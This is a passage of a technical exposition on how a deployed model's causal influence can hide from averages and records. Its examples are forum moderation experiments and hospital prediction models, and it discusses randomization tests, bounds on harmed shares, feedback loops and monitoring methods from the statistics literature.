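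Measuring Z reveals the influence. If the teams merge their records, they will find that the strict filter raises the departure rate from 0 to 1 among users without a notice and lowers it from 1 to 0 among users with one. Setting Z also reveals it, because Y equals X when notices are off for everyone. When Z is a random draw inside the model, an auditor can set it by rerunning a copy of the model with its randomness fixed.

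If the coin is slightly unfair, with P(Z = 1) = q, the average effect is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. For q = 0.49 this is 0.02, which reaches two standard errors in an experiment with about 10,000 users. The analyst would then report that the treatment changed the rate by two percentage points, even though it changed every user's outcome.

### Effects that depend on the share of people treated

Now suppose the operator randomizes authors instead of readers. The model applies the strict setting to the posts of some authors and the lenient setting to the rest, and a removed post disappears for everyone. Let X_i = 1 if user i is under the strict setting, let X̄ be the share of users under it, and let Y_i be the number of abusive posts per thousand that user i sees. A linear model of this is

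Y_i = a + bX_i + cX̄ + e_i

where e_i is noise with an average of zero. The coefficient b is the effect of a user's own setting, and c is the effect of the share. Both arms of the experiment live with the same share, so their expected outcomes are

treated: a + b + cX̄

control: a + cX̄

The difference between the arms is b. Moving the whole forum from lenient to strict raises X̄ from 0 to 1 and changes the expected outcome by b + c, so the comparison between the arms leaves out c entirely.

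On a forum where everybody reads the same posts, b is zero. If visible abuse would be 12.5 per thousand with no authors under the strict setting and 6.5 with all of them, then a = 12.5 and c = −6. An experiment that treats half the authors lowers visible abuse to 9.5 for treated and control users alike. The arms do not differ, and adding users would only make the estimate of zero more precise. Yet the experiment has already cut abuse by 3 per thousand, and full deployment would cut it by 6.

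Interference can also mislead in other ways. With b = 2 and c = −2, the arms differ by 2 but full deployment changes nothing. With b = 1 and c = −3, the arms differ by 1 but full deployment changes the outcome by −2, so the experiment's estimate has the wrong sign.

Estimating c requires varying the share. At a share of 10%, the forum's visible abuse would be 11.9, and at 90% it would be 7.1. Randomizing whole groups or time periods varies the share without confounding it with other changes.

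### Fisher's null hypothesis and Neyman's

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a test of the sharp null hypothesis, which is that the treatment changes nobody's outcome. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) compares this test with Neyman's test of a zero average effect.

Fisher's test assumes the sharp null, under which each user's outcome would have been the same in the other arm, so the analyst can fill in all the missing outcomes. A computer randomly reassigns the labels "strict" and "lenient" thousands of times and calculates a statistic for each assignment, such as the difference between the arms' means. The p-value is the share of assignments in which the statistic is at least as extreme as in the real experiment. The test is valid for any statistic and sample size because it relies only on the randomization.

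Ding shows that the sharp null can be harder to reject in practice than the average null, even though it is the stronger hypothesis. In one of his simulations, 70 of 100 units received a treatment that raised the mean slightly and made outcomes more spread out. Over 1,000 random assignments, Neyman's test rejected a zero average effect 70 times, while Fisher's test, with the difference in means as its statistic, rejected the sharp null only 8 times. Fisher's test reassigns the treatment labels, which mixes the outcomes of the two arms. When the larger arm also has the more variable outcomes, this mixing overstates how much the difference in means varies by chance. In this simulation, it gives a variance about 65% larger than the estimate Neyman's test uses, which itself tends to be too high. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) describes a known remedy for large samples,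 a "studentized" statistic that divides the difference in means by its estimated standard error, with both recalculated for every reassignment.

An auditor therefore cannot treat a failure to reject the sharp null as support for it. The choice of statistic also matters, because a test based on the difference in means will rarely detect effects that cancel out when averaged.

Neyman's formula for the variance of the estimated average effect shows where the missing information lies:

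Var = S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀ − S_τ²/N

N₁ and N₀ are the sizes of the two arms and N is their sum. S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the outcomes with and without treatment, and S_τ² is the variance of the individual effects. Nobody can estimate S_τ² from the data, because that would require both outcomes for the same unit. In the exclusive-or example, if exactly half the units have Z = 1 and the arms are equally large, the three terms add up to zero. The two arms then have exactly the same average outcome, whichever units the lottery picks. But an auditor sees only one lottery, so an exact tie could easily be luck.

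Under pure interference (b = 0), Fisher's test cannot detect the model's influence with any statistic when the experiment treats a fixed number of users. The treated share X̄ is then the same in every possible assignment, so no user's outcome depends on which users the lottery picks. The sharp null is therefore true within that experiment, and the model's influence would appear only in a comparison with treated shares that the experiment never tried.

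### Tests that look beyond the mean

When the outcome is a quantity, effects that cancel out in the mean usually change the shape of the distribution. Suppose users under the lenient filter write an average of 10 posts a week, with a standard deviation of 4. The strict filter adds 3 posts a week for half of them and subtracts 3 for the other half, regardless of how much they wrote before. The mean stays at 10, but the variance rises from 16 to 16 + 9 = 25.

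In *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014) test the null hypothesis that the treatment adds the same constant τ to everyone's outcome. If that is true, the two arms' outcome distributions differ only by a shift. One of their test statistics is the ratio of the two variances. Another is the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which moves one arm's distribution by the estimated average effect and then takes the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. They compute p-values with Fisher's procedure, filling in each person's unobserved outcome by adding τ to the observed one or subtracting τ from it.

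The true τ is unknown, and using an estimate in its place can give wrong p-values, especially with skewed data. Ding and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for τ, repeat the test for values across that interval, take the largest p-value, and add the probability that the interval misses the true value. They applied this method to a large randomized evaluation of Head Start, an American preschool programme, and found significant variation in the programme's effect that the children's age, dual-language status and earlier academic skills did not explain.

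An auditor who only needs to know whether the model influenced anyone can avoid that complication by setting τ to zero, which turns the hypothesis into Fisher's sharp null. The auditor can then use the variance ratio or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to test for influence that the means do not show.

Ding and colleagues also caution that an effect that is constant on one scale may vary on another. For example, a training programme that adds the same amount to everyone's earnings raises the logarithm of earnings more for low earners. They prove that if the two groups' cumulative distribution curves never cross, some rescaling of the outcome makes the effect look constant. This problem does not arise when the means are equal but the distributions differ, because the curves must then cross and no increasing transformation of the outcome can turn the difference into a constant shift.

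Kernel tests compare entire distributions at once. A kernel k(y, y′) is a function that scores how similar two outcomes are. *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2018) uses one to represent each outcome distribution as a point in an abstract space, and defines the kernel treatment effect as the distance between two such points. Squared, that distance is

E[k(Y₁, Y₁′)] + E[k(Y₀, Y₀′)] − 2E[k(Y₁, Y₀)]

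where Y₁ and Y₁′ are independent draws from the treated distribution and Y₀ and Y₀′ are independent draws from the control distribution. In words, it is the average similarity within each arm minus twice the average similarity between arms.

Suppose every control user writes 10 posts, while treated users write 7 or 13 with equal probability. With the kernel k(y, y′) = yy′, the distance between the two distributions is the difference between their means, which is zero. With k(y, y′) = exp(−(y − y′)²/18), the squared distance is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35. *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) notes that kernel methods can capture all features of a distribution, but this depends on choosing a kernel of the second type. Kernels also work for outcomes without a useful mean, such as the text of users' posts. *An Efficient Doubly-Robust Test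 for the Kernel Treatment Effect* (2023) describes earlier work on conditional versions, which compare the distributions among people with the same recorded characteristics.

None of this helps with a yes-or-no outcome unless the auditor also has information about the users. A single rate fixes the whole distribution of such an outcome, so equal rates mean equal variances, equal curves and a kernel distance of zero. An influence on a numerical outcome can also go undetected. If each user's number of posts under the strict filter were 20 minus their number under the lenient one, heavy posters would post little and light posters would post a lot. The two distributions would still be identical if the one under the lenient filter were symmetric around 10. Ding and colleagues find it hard to imagine a large varying effect in practice that leaves the two curves parallel. That is reasonable for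 test scores or earnings, but for clicks, departures and other binary outcomes, the curves are identical whenever gains and losses are equally common.

| | Comparing means | Testing for variation or comparing whole distributions | Comparing within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite effects, yes-or-no outcome | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the data record the groups |
| Opposite effects, numerical outcome | Misses it | Usually finds it | Finds it if the data record the groups |
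| Exclusive-or with a fair coin | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if somebody records or sets Z |
| Effect through the share treated | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### Bounds on the share of people harmed

Even when the tests find nothing, the outcome rates limit how much influence there can be. Let Y = 1 mean that a user stays on the forum, which is the good outcome, and let p₀ and p₁ be the rates of staying under the lenient and strict filters. Let h be the share of users harmed by the strict filter, who would stay under the lenient filter but leave under the strict one, and let g be the share who gain from it, who would do the reverse.

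Everyone else has the same outcome under both filters, so g − h = p₁ − p₀, or h = g + p₀ − p₁. Neither share can be negative, which makes h at least 0 and at least p₀ − p₁. The harmed users all stay under the lenient filter, so h is at most p₀. They all leave under the strict one, so h is also at most 1 − p₁. Together:

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

With retention at 0.5 in both arms, h can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, write the bounds in terms of a quantity ξ that the experiment leaves undetermined. It equals g + h, the share of users whose outcome the filter changes in either direction:

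|p₁ − p₀| ≤ ξ ≤ 1 − |p₀ + p₁ − 1|

When the outcome's probability is 0.5 in both arms, ξ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the outcome instead happened to 1% of users in each arm, the filter could have changed at most 2% of outcomes. Hidden influence can therefore be largest when the outcome's probability is near 0.5.

If the rates are equal, no analysis of X and Y alone can show whether the model changed any outcomes, unless everyone or no one has the outcome, in which case it changed none. A larger sample does not help, because even an infinite one would supply only p₀ and p₁. With numerical outcomes, a difference in the shape of the distributions would prove some influence, but identical distributions leave the same uncertainty. An analysis of X and Y from an experiment at one fixed share cannot rule out an effect that operates through the share. The obstacle to measuring individual effects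 is still that a trial does not show which outcomes belong to the same person. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) splits harm into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not, and this obstacle applies to both.

Knowing whether each user is a newcomer or a veteran narrows the bounds on h. Among newcomers, with rates of 0.2 and 0.8, h lies between 0 and 0.2. Among veterans, with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, h lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Averaging the two groups gives 0.3 to 0.5 for the whole forum, so the strict filter harms at least 30% of users. Because the average effect is zero, the filter benefits an equal share, so it changes the outcomes of at least 60% of users.

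Kallus proves the general result. Let L stand for everything recorded about a user before treatment, and let p₀(L) and p₁(L) be the rates among users with the same L. The tightest bounds that the data allow are

E[max(0, p₀(L) − p₁(L))] ≤ h ≤ E[min(p₀(L), 1 − p₁(L))]

The lower bound is above zero only if the treatment has a negative average effect in some recorded group. The bounds meet only if, for practically every value of L, the outcome is certain in at least one arm. The exclusive-or example satisfies that condition once the data include Z, and h is then exactly 0.5. In ordinary cases, randomization alone does not determine the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1). *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025), for example, identifies it by adding two assumptions about a covariate.

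Chance differences between the arms can inflate the estimated lower bound. Suppose the filter has no effect and an analyst divides 20,000 users into 100 groups, each with 100 users per arm and retention near 0.5. About half the estimated group effects will be negative by chance, and putting them into the formula gives a "harmed" share of nearly 3%. Kallus develops an estimator that limits such errors and still gives valid, though wider, bounds when the model of how outcomes depend on L is mostly wrong. It also assumes no interference.

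### Adding records of what people choose

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that passive records can narrow these bounds precisely because they are confounded. In their opening example, 10% of patients die in both arms of a drug trial. The drug might do nothing, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Suppose patients then choose for themselves whether to take the drug, and nobody dies in either group. If the drug affected no one, 10% would still die whatever they chose. So the drug must affect some patients, and the patients must somehow have known which choice was safe for them.

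In general, let m be the rate of good outcomes when people choose for themselves. If m is higher than p₁, some people do better by choosing than they would if everyone had the treatment, and they can only be people who avoided a treatment that would have harmed them. If m is lower than p₀, some people chose a treatment that harmed them. The lower bound on the harmed share becomes

h ≥ max(0, p₀ − p₁, m − p₁, p₀ − m)

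In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) explain that this works because comparing universal treatment with any other way of allocating treatment gives a valid lower bound on harm, and letting people choose for themselves is one such way.

Suppose the forum's operator ends the experiment and lets users pick their filter. Newcomers pick the strict one, veterans pick the lenient one, and 80% of each group stays. Then m − p₁ = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is the same lower bound that the membership records gave, but this calculation doesn't require knowing how long anyone has been a member. If users had picked at random, m would have been 0.5 and the calculation would have given a lower bound of 0.

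The choices work as a substitute for the missing group label. Dawid and Senn show how to recover the rate that no data set contains directly, the retention of users who would pick the strict filter but get the lenient one:

(p₀ − P(stays and picks lenient)) / P(picks strict) = (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2

In their *Rejoinder* (2024) to Mueller and Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud prove that whenever combined randomized and observational data establish that a treatment harms somebody, the same data also show a harmful average effect among people who would choose the treatment or among people who would not. An auditor can therefore work with average effects in groups, without reasoning about one person's outcomes both with and without the treatment.

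In Mueller and Pearl's main example, 49% of men in a trial survive with a drug and 21% without it, while 70% survive when men decide for themselves whether to take it. Together, these figures give upper and lower bounds that meet, so the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The trial results for women are practically the same, but the observational data differ, and the bounds give 28% saved and none killed. Dawid and Senn object that such exact answers require extreme conditions. The male figures imply that men who would refuse the drug always die if they receive it, and that men who would take it always die without it. With the same trial rates but less peculiar observational data, the possible range for the share harmed narrows only from 0–21% to 0–12%.

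Their more damaging objection is to the assumption that the trial and the records describe the same kind of people, behaving in the same way. They cite TARGET, an arthritis study with two nearly identical sub-studies, whose patients differed importantly from the start and whose outcomes differed even between the groups on the same drug. Mueller and Pearl themselves note that taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that can change a patient's response. On a forum, a user who asked for a strict filter may well tolerate removals better than one who received it by lottery. The assumption can be partly checked, because the share of users who pick a filter and stay cannot exceed the retention rate in that filter's experimental arm. On the forum, the share is 0.4 and the retention rate is 0.5, so the data pass. But small differences between the two populations would also pass, and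 could create or hide a modest lower bound.

Much of the dispute is about medical decisions, not detection. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided" because withholding a drug from men for fear of harming some of them would lower overall survival from 49% to 21%. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that statisticians should not prescribe what decision-makers value. An auditor can use the bounds to look for influence without taking a side.

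Dawid and Senn also doubt that a person has a definite outcome under the treatment they did not receive, which affects what it means to say that a share of people was harmed. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allow outcomes to remain random even when all their causes are fixed, and find that, without further assumptions, this leaves the bounds unchanged. In an example with the same trial rates of 49% and 21% but new observational data, the upper bound on harm is 0.21 from the trial alone and 0.16 when the observational data are added. It falls to 0.115 if one also assumes that the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery.

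Under that last assumption, the remaining "harm" is due to chance. A patient might have recovered without the treatment and failed to recover with it, even though the treatment improved the odds. Even if the treatment is useless and everyone recovers with probability c in either arm, a share c(1 − c) counts as harmed. In a forum with 50% retention, 25% of users would count as harmed by a filter that changed nobody's chance of staying. So if users' decisions to stay are partly random, a large possible share of harmed users need not reflect any influence of the model. A lower bound above zero on that share still does, because it requires a group in which the filter reduced the retention rate.

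## Hospital prediction models whose effects disappear from their own records

Hospitals use prediction models to warn staff about patients who are likely to deteriorate, die or return soon after discharge. Staff act on the warnings, and the outcomes go into the records that the hospital uses to check the model's accuracy. A model can therefore look less accurate because acting on its warnings saved patients, or more accurate because acting on them did harm.

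### An alert that prevents what it predicts

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 200 of them would have a cardiac arrest with probability 0.5 and the other 800 with probability 0.05. A model picks out the 200 correctly and sends an alert for each, and the treatment that follows cuts their risk to 0.05. The expected results are:

| | Nobody sees the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
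|---|---|---|
| Arrests among the 200 patients with an alert | 100 | 10 |
| Arrests among the 800 patients without one | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value (patients with an alert who have an arrest) | 50% | 5% |
| Negative predictive value (patients without an alert who have no arrest) | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity (arrests that an alert preceded) | 71% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a random patient who had the event scored higher than a random patient who did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

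When doctors act on the alerts, the arrest rate is 5% both for patients who had an alert and for those who didn't. Alerts and arrests are therefore independent in the records, even though the model prevented 90 arrests. Treatment offsets the risk here much as the moderation model offsets a raid. A model that sent 200 alerts at random, in a hospital where everyone's risk was 5%, would leave the same records. The hospital could notice that arrests had fallen from 140 to 50, but other changes during the same period might explain the fall.

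Even if treatment left the risk at 0.08 instead of 0.05, the two groups would differ by only 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. If treatment lowered the risk to 0.02, the alert would seem to mark the patients at lowest risk.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project to predict deaths from pneumonia in which one method learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that these patients did have a lower risk than other pneumonia patients, because they got care quickly and received aggressive treatment. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home, so using this rule might have denied people with asthma the care that kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem because this method produced readable rules, and they decided that their more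 accurate neural networks were too risky to use. The hidden influence in this case was the doctors' treatment, but a model's successful alerts leave the same kind of pattern in the data used to train the next model.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, conclude that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrate this with a published hospital model. They took patients whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, relabelled some of them as treated, and erased the bad outcomes of some of those. The AUC fell substantially as they raised both proportions, although the model and its scores had not changed. A hospital that interpreted such a fall as model failure might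 retire a model that was saving lives.

### Predictions that come true because treatment stops

A model can also stay accurate because it does harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as the model predicted. The death then goes into the data for the next version of the model, which predicts even lower survival for similar patients.

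van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen. In their main example, also hypothetical, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It decides to keep the treatment for those with the best predicted survival, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

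Suppose there are 500 patients of each kind. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive six months. Without it, the figures are 60% and 20%. The new policy lowers the number of survivors from 500 to 400, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients it predicted would do badly now do worse.

The formal result covers a model with one yes-or-no feature X, a treatment that patients either get or don't get, and an outcome Y that is 0 or 1. The hospital treats a patient if the predicted probability of Y = 1 is above a threshold. The proof also assumes that:

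- before the model arrived, the hospital treated everyone or no one;
- with the model, it treats one of the two groups and not the other;
- the mix of patients stays the same;
- both outcomes occur in both groups, before and after.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This must happen if the treatment raises the probability of Y = 1 in both groups. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the group with the lower prediction loses a treatment that raised its probability. If the hospital used to treat no one, the group with the higher prediction gains one. Either way, the difference between the groups moves in the direction the model predicted, whether or not the model was accurate to begin with. If the treatment lowers the probability in both groups, the AUC falls.

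Harm has a separate condition. The model harms a group if the new policy withdraws a treatment that helped that group or introduces one that hurts it. Putting the two conditions together gives eight cases:

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
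| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The cardiac alert belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy model in the last. The same rise in AUC can accompany harm or benefit, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what the hospital did before. In numerical experiments with treatment effects that van Amsterdam and colleagues consider reasonable, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment did not work very differently in the two groups.

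Calibration is more informative. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, treatment did not change or had no average effect. In the cardiac example, only 5% of the 200 patients with a score of 0.5 had an arrest. A calibration check would therefore show that something had changed, but not what, because a healthier intake of patients could produce the same discrepancy. Good calibration also does not rule out effects that cancel out among patients with the same score.

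The theorem's assumptions also differ greatly from ordinary practice, where doctors already treat some patients and not others, and models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

### Retraining on altered records

The usual remedy for poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. Retraining the cardiac alert would be dangerous, because the recent data show a 5% risk for everyone. The retrained model would stop sending alerts, and the 200 patients' risk would return to 50%.

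Two groups have simulated retraining on real patient records, with opposite assumptions about how the model affects patients. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, assumed that a wrong prediction of death leads to the patient's death if the doctor trusts it. They used 31,269 stays from the intensive care database MIMIC-IV, in which about 10% of patients died. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, and the simulated doctor trusted it, they changed the record to a death. They then updated the model on the altered records and reset its threshold, aiming for a false positive rate of 20%.

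After repeated updates of a logistic regression model, its AUC on untouched test records was still stable, but its false positive rate kept climbing. The AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, and that order stayed roughly the same. But the threshold above which the model predicted death had moved. When doctors followed the model only some of the time, the false positive rate rose more slowly.

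Adam and colleagues recommend the false positive rate as a more reliable warning sign than the AUC. But they could calculate it only because they had kept a set of records that the model had not affected, and a real hospital has only the affected ones. Their simulation, which they describe as a worst-case analysis, assumes that a patient always dies when doctors trust a false prediction of death. Under that assumption, if doctors trusted every prediction, every false positive would become a recorded death and the hospital would measure a false positive rate of zero. Adam and colleagues also propose testing whether the model correctly predicts a larger share of recorded deaths after deployment than before. A hospital could run that test, though a change in its patients could produce the same result.

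Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the use of prediction models with data on 130,000 patients from MIMIC-IV and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They assumed mainly that correct predictions save lives. In the first of three scenarios, they split the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in intensive care, simulated its use in the next period and retrained it. During each simulated deployment, they changed a fraction of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They also changed the outcomes of 1% of certain negative predictions to bad ones, to represent neglect of patients predicted to be safe.

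With the fraction at only 5%, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity (the share of survivors whom the model correctly left unflagged) from 0.44 to 0.27. For the version published in a journal, ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a relative loss in specificity of 9% to 39%. A fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a relative loss of 39%.

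The second scenario shows that a model's influence on one outcome may have little effect on the figures for another. A hospital first uses a model that predicts kidney injury and later builds a model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When the first model's alerts prevented half of the injuries that the model correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The second model's specificity was 0.54, compared with 0.63 if the first model had never existed. Its AUC fell less, from 0.86 to 0.83, and an AUC of 0.83 would not lead anyone to suspect that an earlier model had prevented so many deaths.

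In the third scenario, both models run at once, and acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition so that the other's no longer applies. When staff acted on 75% of correct alerts, the share of predictions that were both still valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death.

Vaid and colleagues tried excluding patients whose care the model had changed, and also giving the retrained model a marker for those patients. Neither method fully restored performance, and both require a record of which predictions staff acted on. They warn that without that record, a model's true effect on care may be impossible to measure.

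### Monitoring a model that doctors act on

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, ask what a hospital should monitor instead of the raw figures. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. If doctors respond to high scores by booking more follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, and the appointments help, the observed positive predictive value is too low and the negative predictive value too high.

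The quantity that keeps its meaning is the predictive value under a fixed treatment:

P(Y(a) = 1 | the model predicts Y = 1 under treatment a)

For the cardiac alert with a = "no extra treatment", this is 50%, whatever the doctors do. It is hard to estimate when most flagged patients get treatment. Feng and colleagues weight each patient by one over the probability of the treatment that patient received. Suppose doctors treat 180 of the 200 flagged patients and choose the other 20 without regard to prognosis. Ten of the 20 have an arrest. Each flagged patient had a one-in-ten chance of going untreated, so each of the 20 counts ten times, and the estimate is 100/200, or 50%.

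This calculation needs two assumptions unless the hospital assigns treatment at random:

- **Positivity**: every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. If doctors treat all 200 flagged patients, nobody is left to count. Feng and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate.
- **Conditional exchangeability**: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how they would fare under either treatment. If doctors leave untreated the 20 patients who look healthiest, and only two of them have an arrest, the estimate falls to 10%.

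The data cannot confirm either assumption. Randomizing treatment guarantees both, but for many treatments that would be hard to justify.

Feng and colleagues also consider a stricter criterion that does not use the weights. The model predicts a separate risk for each treatment, and the hospital checks whether the prediction for the treatment a patient actually received was too extreme. A cardiac model that predicted a risk of 0.5 without treatment and 0.05 with it would pass this test however many patients the doctors treated. This criterion does not require positivity, but it still requires exchangeability if doctors choose the treatment. An alarm is also harder to interpret, because it may reflect a small group of patients for whom the model was wrong from the start.

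In the simulations, this criterion was the most reliable of the methods that accounted for treatment at detecting a deterioration in the model. Monitoring the raw predictive values was erratic. This method was the fastest when the model deteriorated for all patients, partly because the raw positive predictive value had already dropped on deployment, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Randomized data sped up detection only when the deterioration concerned the treatment that doctors rarely chose.

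Another option, described in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), is to follow only the patients who receive standard care. Doctors choose who these patients are, so the group is unrepresentative, but the bias cancels out of comparisons over time if it stays constant. That assumption is doubtful during the months when doctors are learning how far to trust a new model.

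Ansari and colleagues doubt that exchangeability holds for most published models. Their developers wanted to predict outcomes and did not record everything that influences a doctor's choice. Such models often treat an intervention as a sign of higher risk, because sicker patients receive it. Ansari and colleagues instead correct the observed figures with an estimate of what the treatment does. If D is the bad outcome and A now stands for an alert, the positive predictive value without the model is

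P(D | A) − CE/P(A)

where CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes. They calculate CE as the treatment's average effect on treated patients times the share of patients treated, after deployment minus before. In the cardiac example, treatment lowers the risk by 0.45 for the 20% of patients who receive it, and nobody received it before, so CE is −0.09. The corrected value is 0.05 + 0.09/0.2 = 0.5, as it should be. The negative predictive value needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts.

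CE is the number that an auditor looking for hidden influence would most like to know, since it gives the 90 prevented arrests (0.09 × 1,000). But calculating it requires knowing how well the treatment works in these patients, which again requires a randomized trial or an assumption of exchangeability. The formula also credits the model with every change in treatment since deployment, including any caused by a new blood test or guideline. The methods of Feng and colleagues monitor whether the model's predictions are right and do not measure CE. Feng and colleagues say that measuring the model's overall effect on patients would require a different kind of randomization. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performativity, similarly notes that monitoring of this kind presupposes that the model's causal effect is identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions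 together determine it.

### What hospitals have observed

Researchers changed the outcomes by computer in all these simulations, so the results show how the records would change if models influenced patients in the assumed way, but not how often real models do. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* stated that nobody had yet observed feedback loops from deployed models in healthcare.

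Observations since then are often ambiguous for the reasons van Amsterdam and colleagues give. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an evaluation at a large academic hospital found that the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and sent alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. The simplest explanation is that the model predicts poorly, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that successful treatment could also lower a model's measured accuracy after deployment. They don't claim that this happened with the sepsis model, and the accuracy figures alone can't show whether it did.

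Following a model for longer does not remove the ambiguity. *Validation is not enough* tracked four deployed clinical systems for 18 to 24 months and compared the first six months with the rest. The models and their thresholds stayed the same, so any change in performance came from the conditions in which they operated, which include new kinds of patients and new recording habits as well as doctors' responses to the models.

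Few studies have a control group. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds only a handful of trials that randomized groups of patients or staff, or introduced a model in stages, including the trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system. Many other studies compare outcomes before and after deployment. The review cites evidence that many early-warning systems do not change mortality and that some may lengthen stays in intensive care. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* finds that two of 20 studies evaluated a tool after deployment, one of them by interviewing 16 clinicians.

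The most direct evidence would come from a hospital that published its routine accuracy figures alongside a trial of the same model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model. With the cardiac alert, caregivers who had the model would see about 50 arrests per 1,000 patients and the others about 140, while the routine AUC would be 0.5. If the alerts were random and useless, the AUC would also be 0.5, but both groups would see the same arrest rate.

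## Estimating a model's influence from logs without an experiment

Regulators and academics can rarely run a trial on somebody else's platform, and an operator may have ethical or commercial reasons not to run one. Any of them may still have logs, which are records of the model's inputs, its outputs and what happened next. Estimating an effect from logs requires cases in which the model gave different outputs in the same circumstances, and many models never vary their outputs in this way.

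### Same input, same output

In the forum example with calm days and raid days, the raw averages did not show the effect of strictness, but the logs contained both strict and lenient days of each type. An analyst who knew which days had raids could compare strict and lenient days within each type and average the differences to get the correct effect. Adjusting for a recorded confounder can therefore reveal an effect even when the raw data show no correlation.

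Now suppose the model is strict on every raid day and lenient on every calm day. The logs then have a mean of 5 posts on lenient calm days and 9 on strict raid days. Raids might add 4 posts while strictness does nothing, or raids might add 15 while strictness removes 11. Any pair of effects fits the logs equally well if raids add 4 more posts than strictness removes, and more days of the same kind would not help.

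The missing condition is overlap, also called positivity, which the methods for monitoring hospital models need too. If U is the model's output and Z is everything that influences both the output and the outcome, overlap means that P(U = u | Z = z) > 0 for every output u of interest and every z that occurs. A deterministic model violates this whenever Z includes all of its inputs. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, add that users interact with a platform over many time steps, so Z can include a long history of past behaviour and outputs. Adjusting for more of that history leaves fewer comparable cases.

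### Separating a prediction from its input

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study performative predictions, such as a lender's forecast that an applicant will default, which raises the interest rate and makes default more likely. If X stands for the applicant's features, Ŷ = f(X) for the prediction and Y for the outcome, the quantity they want is

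M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

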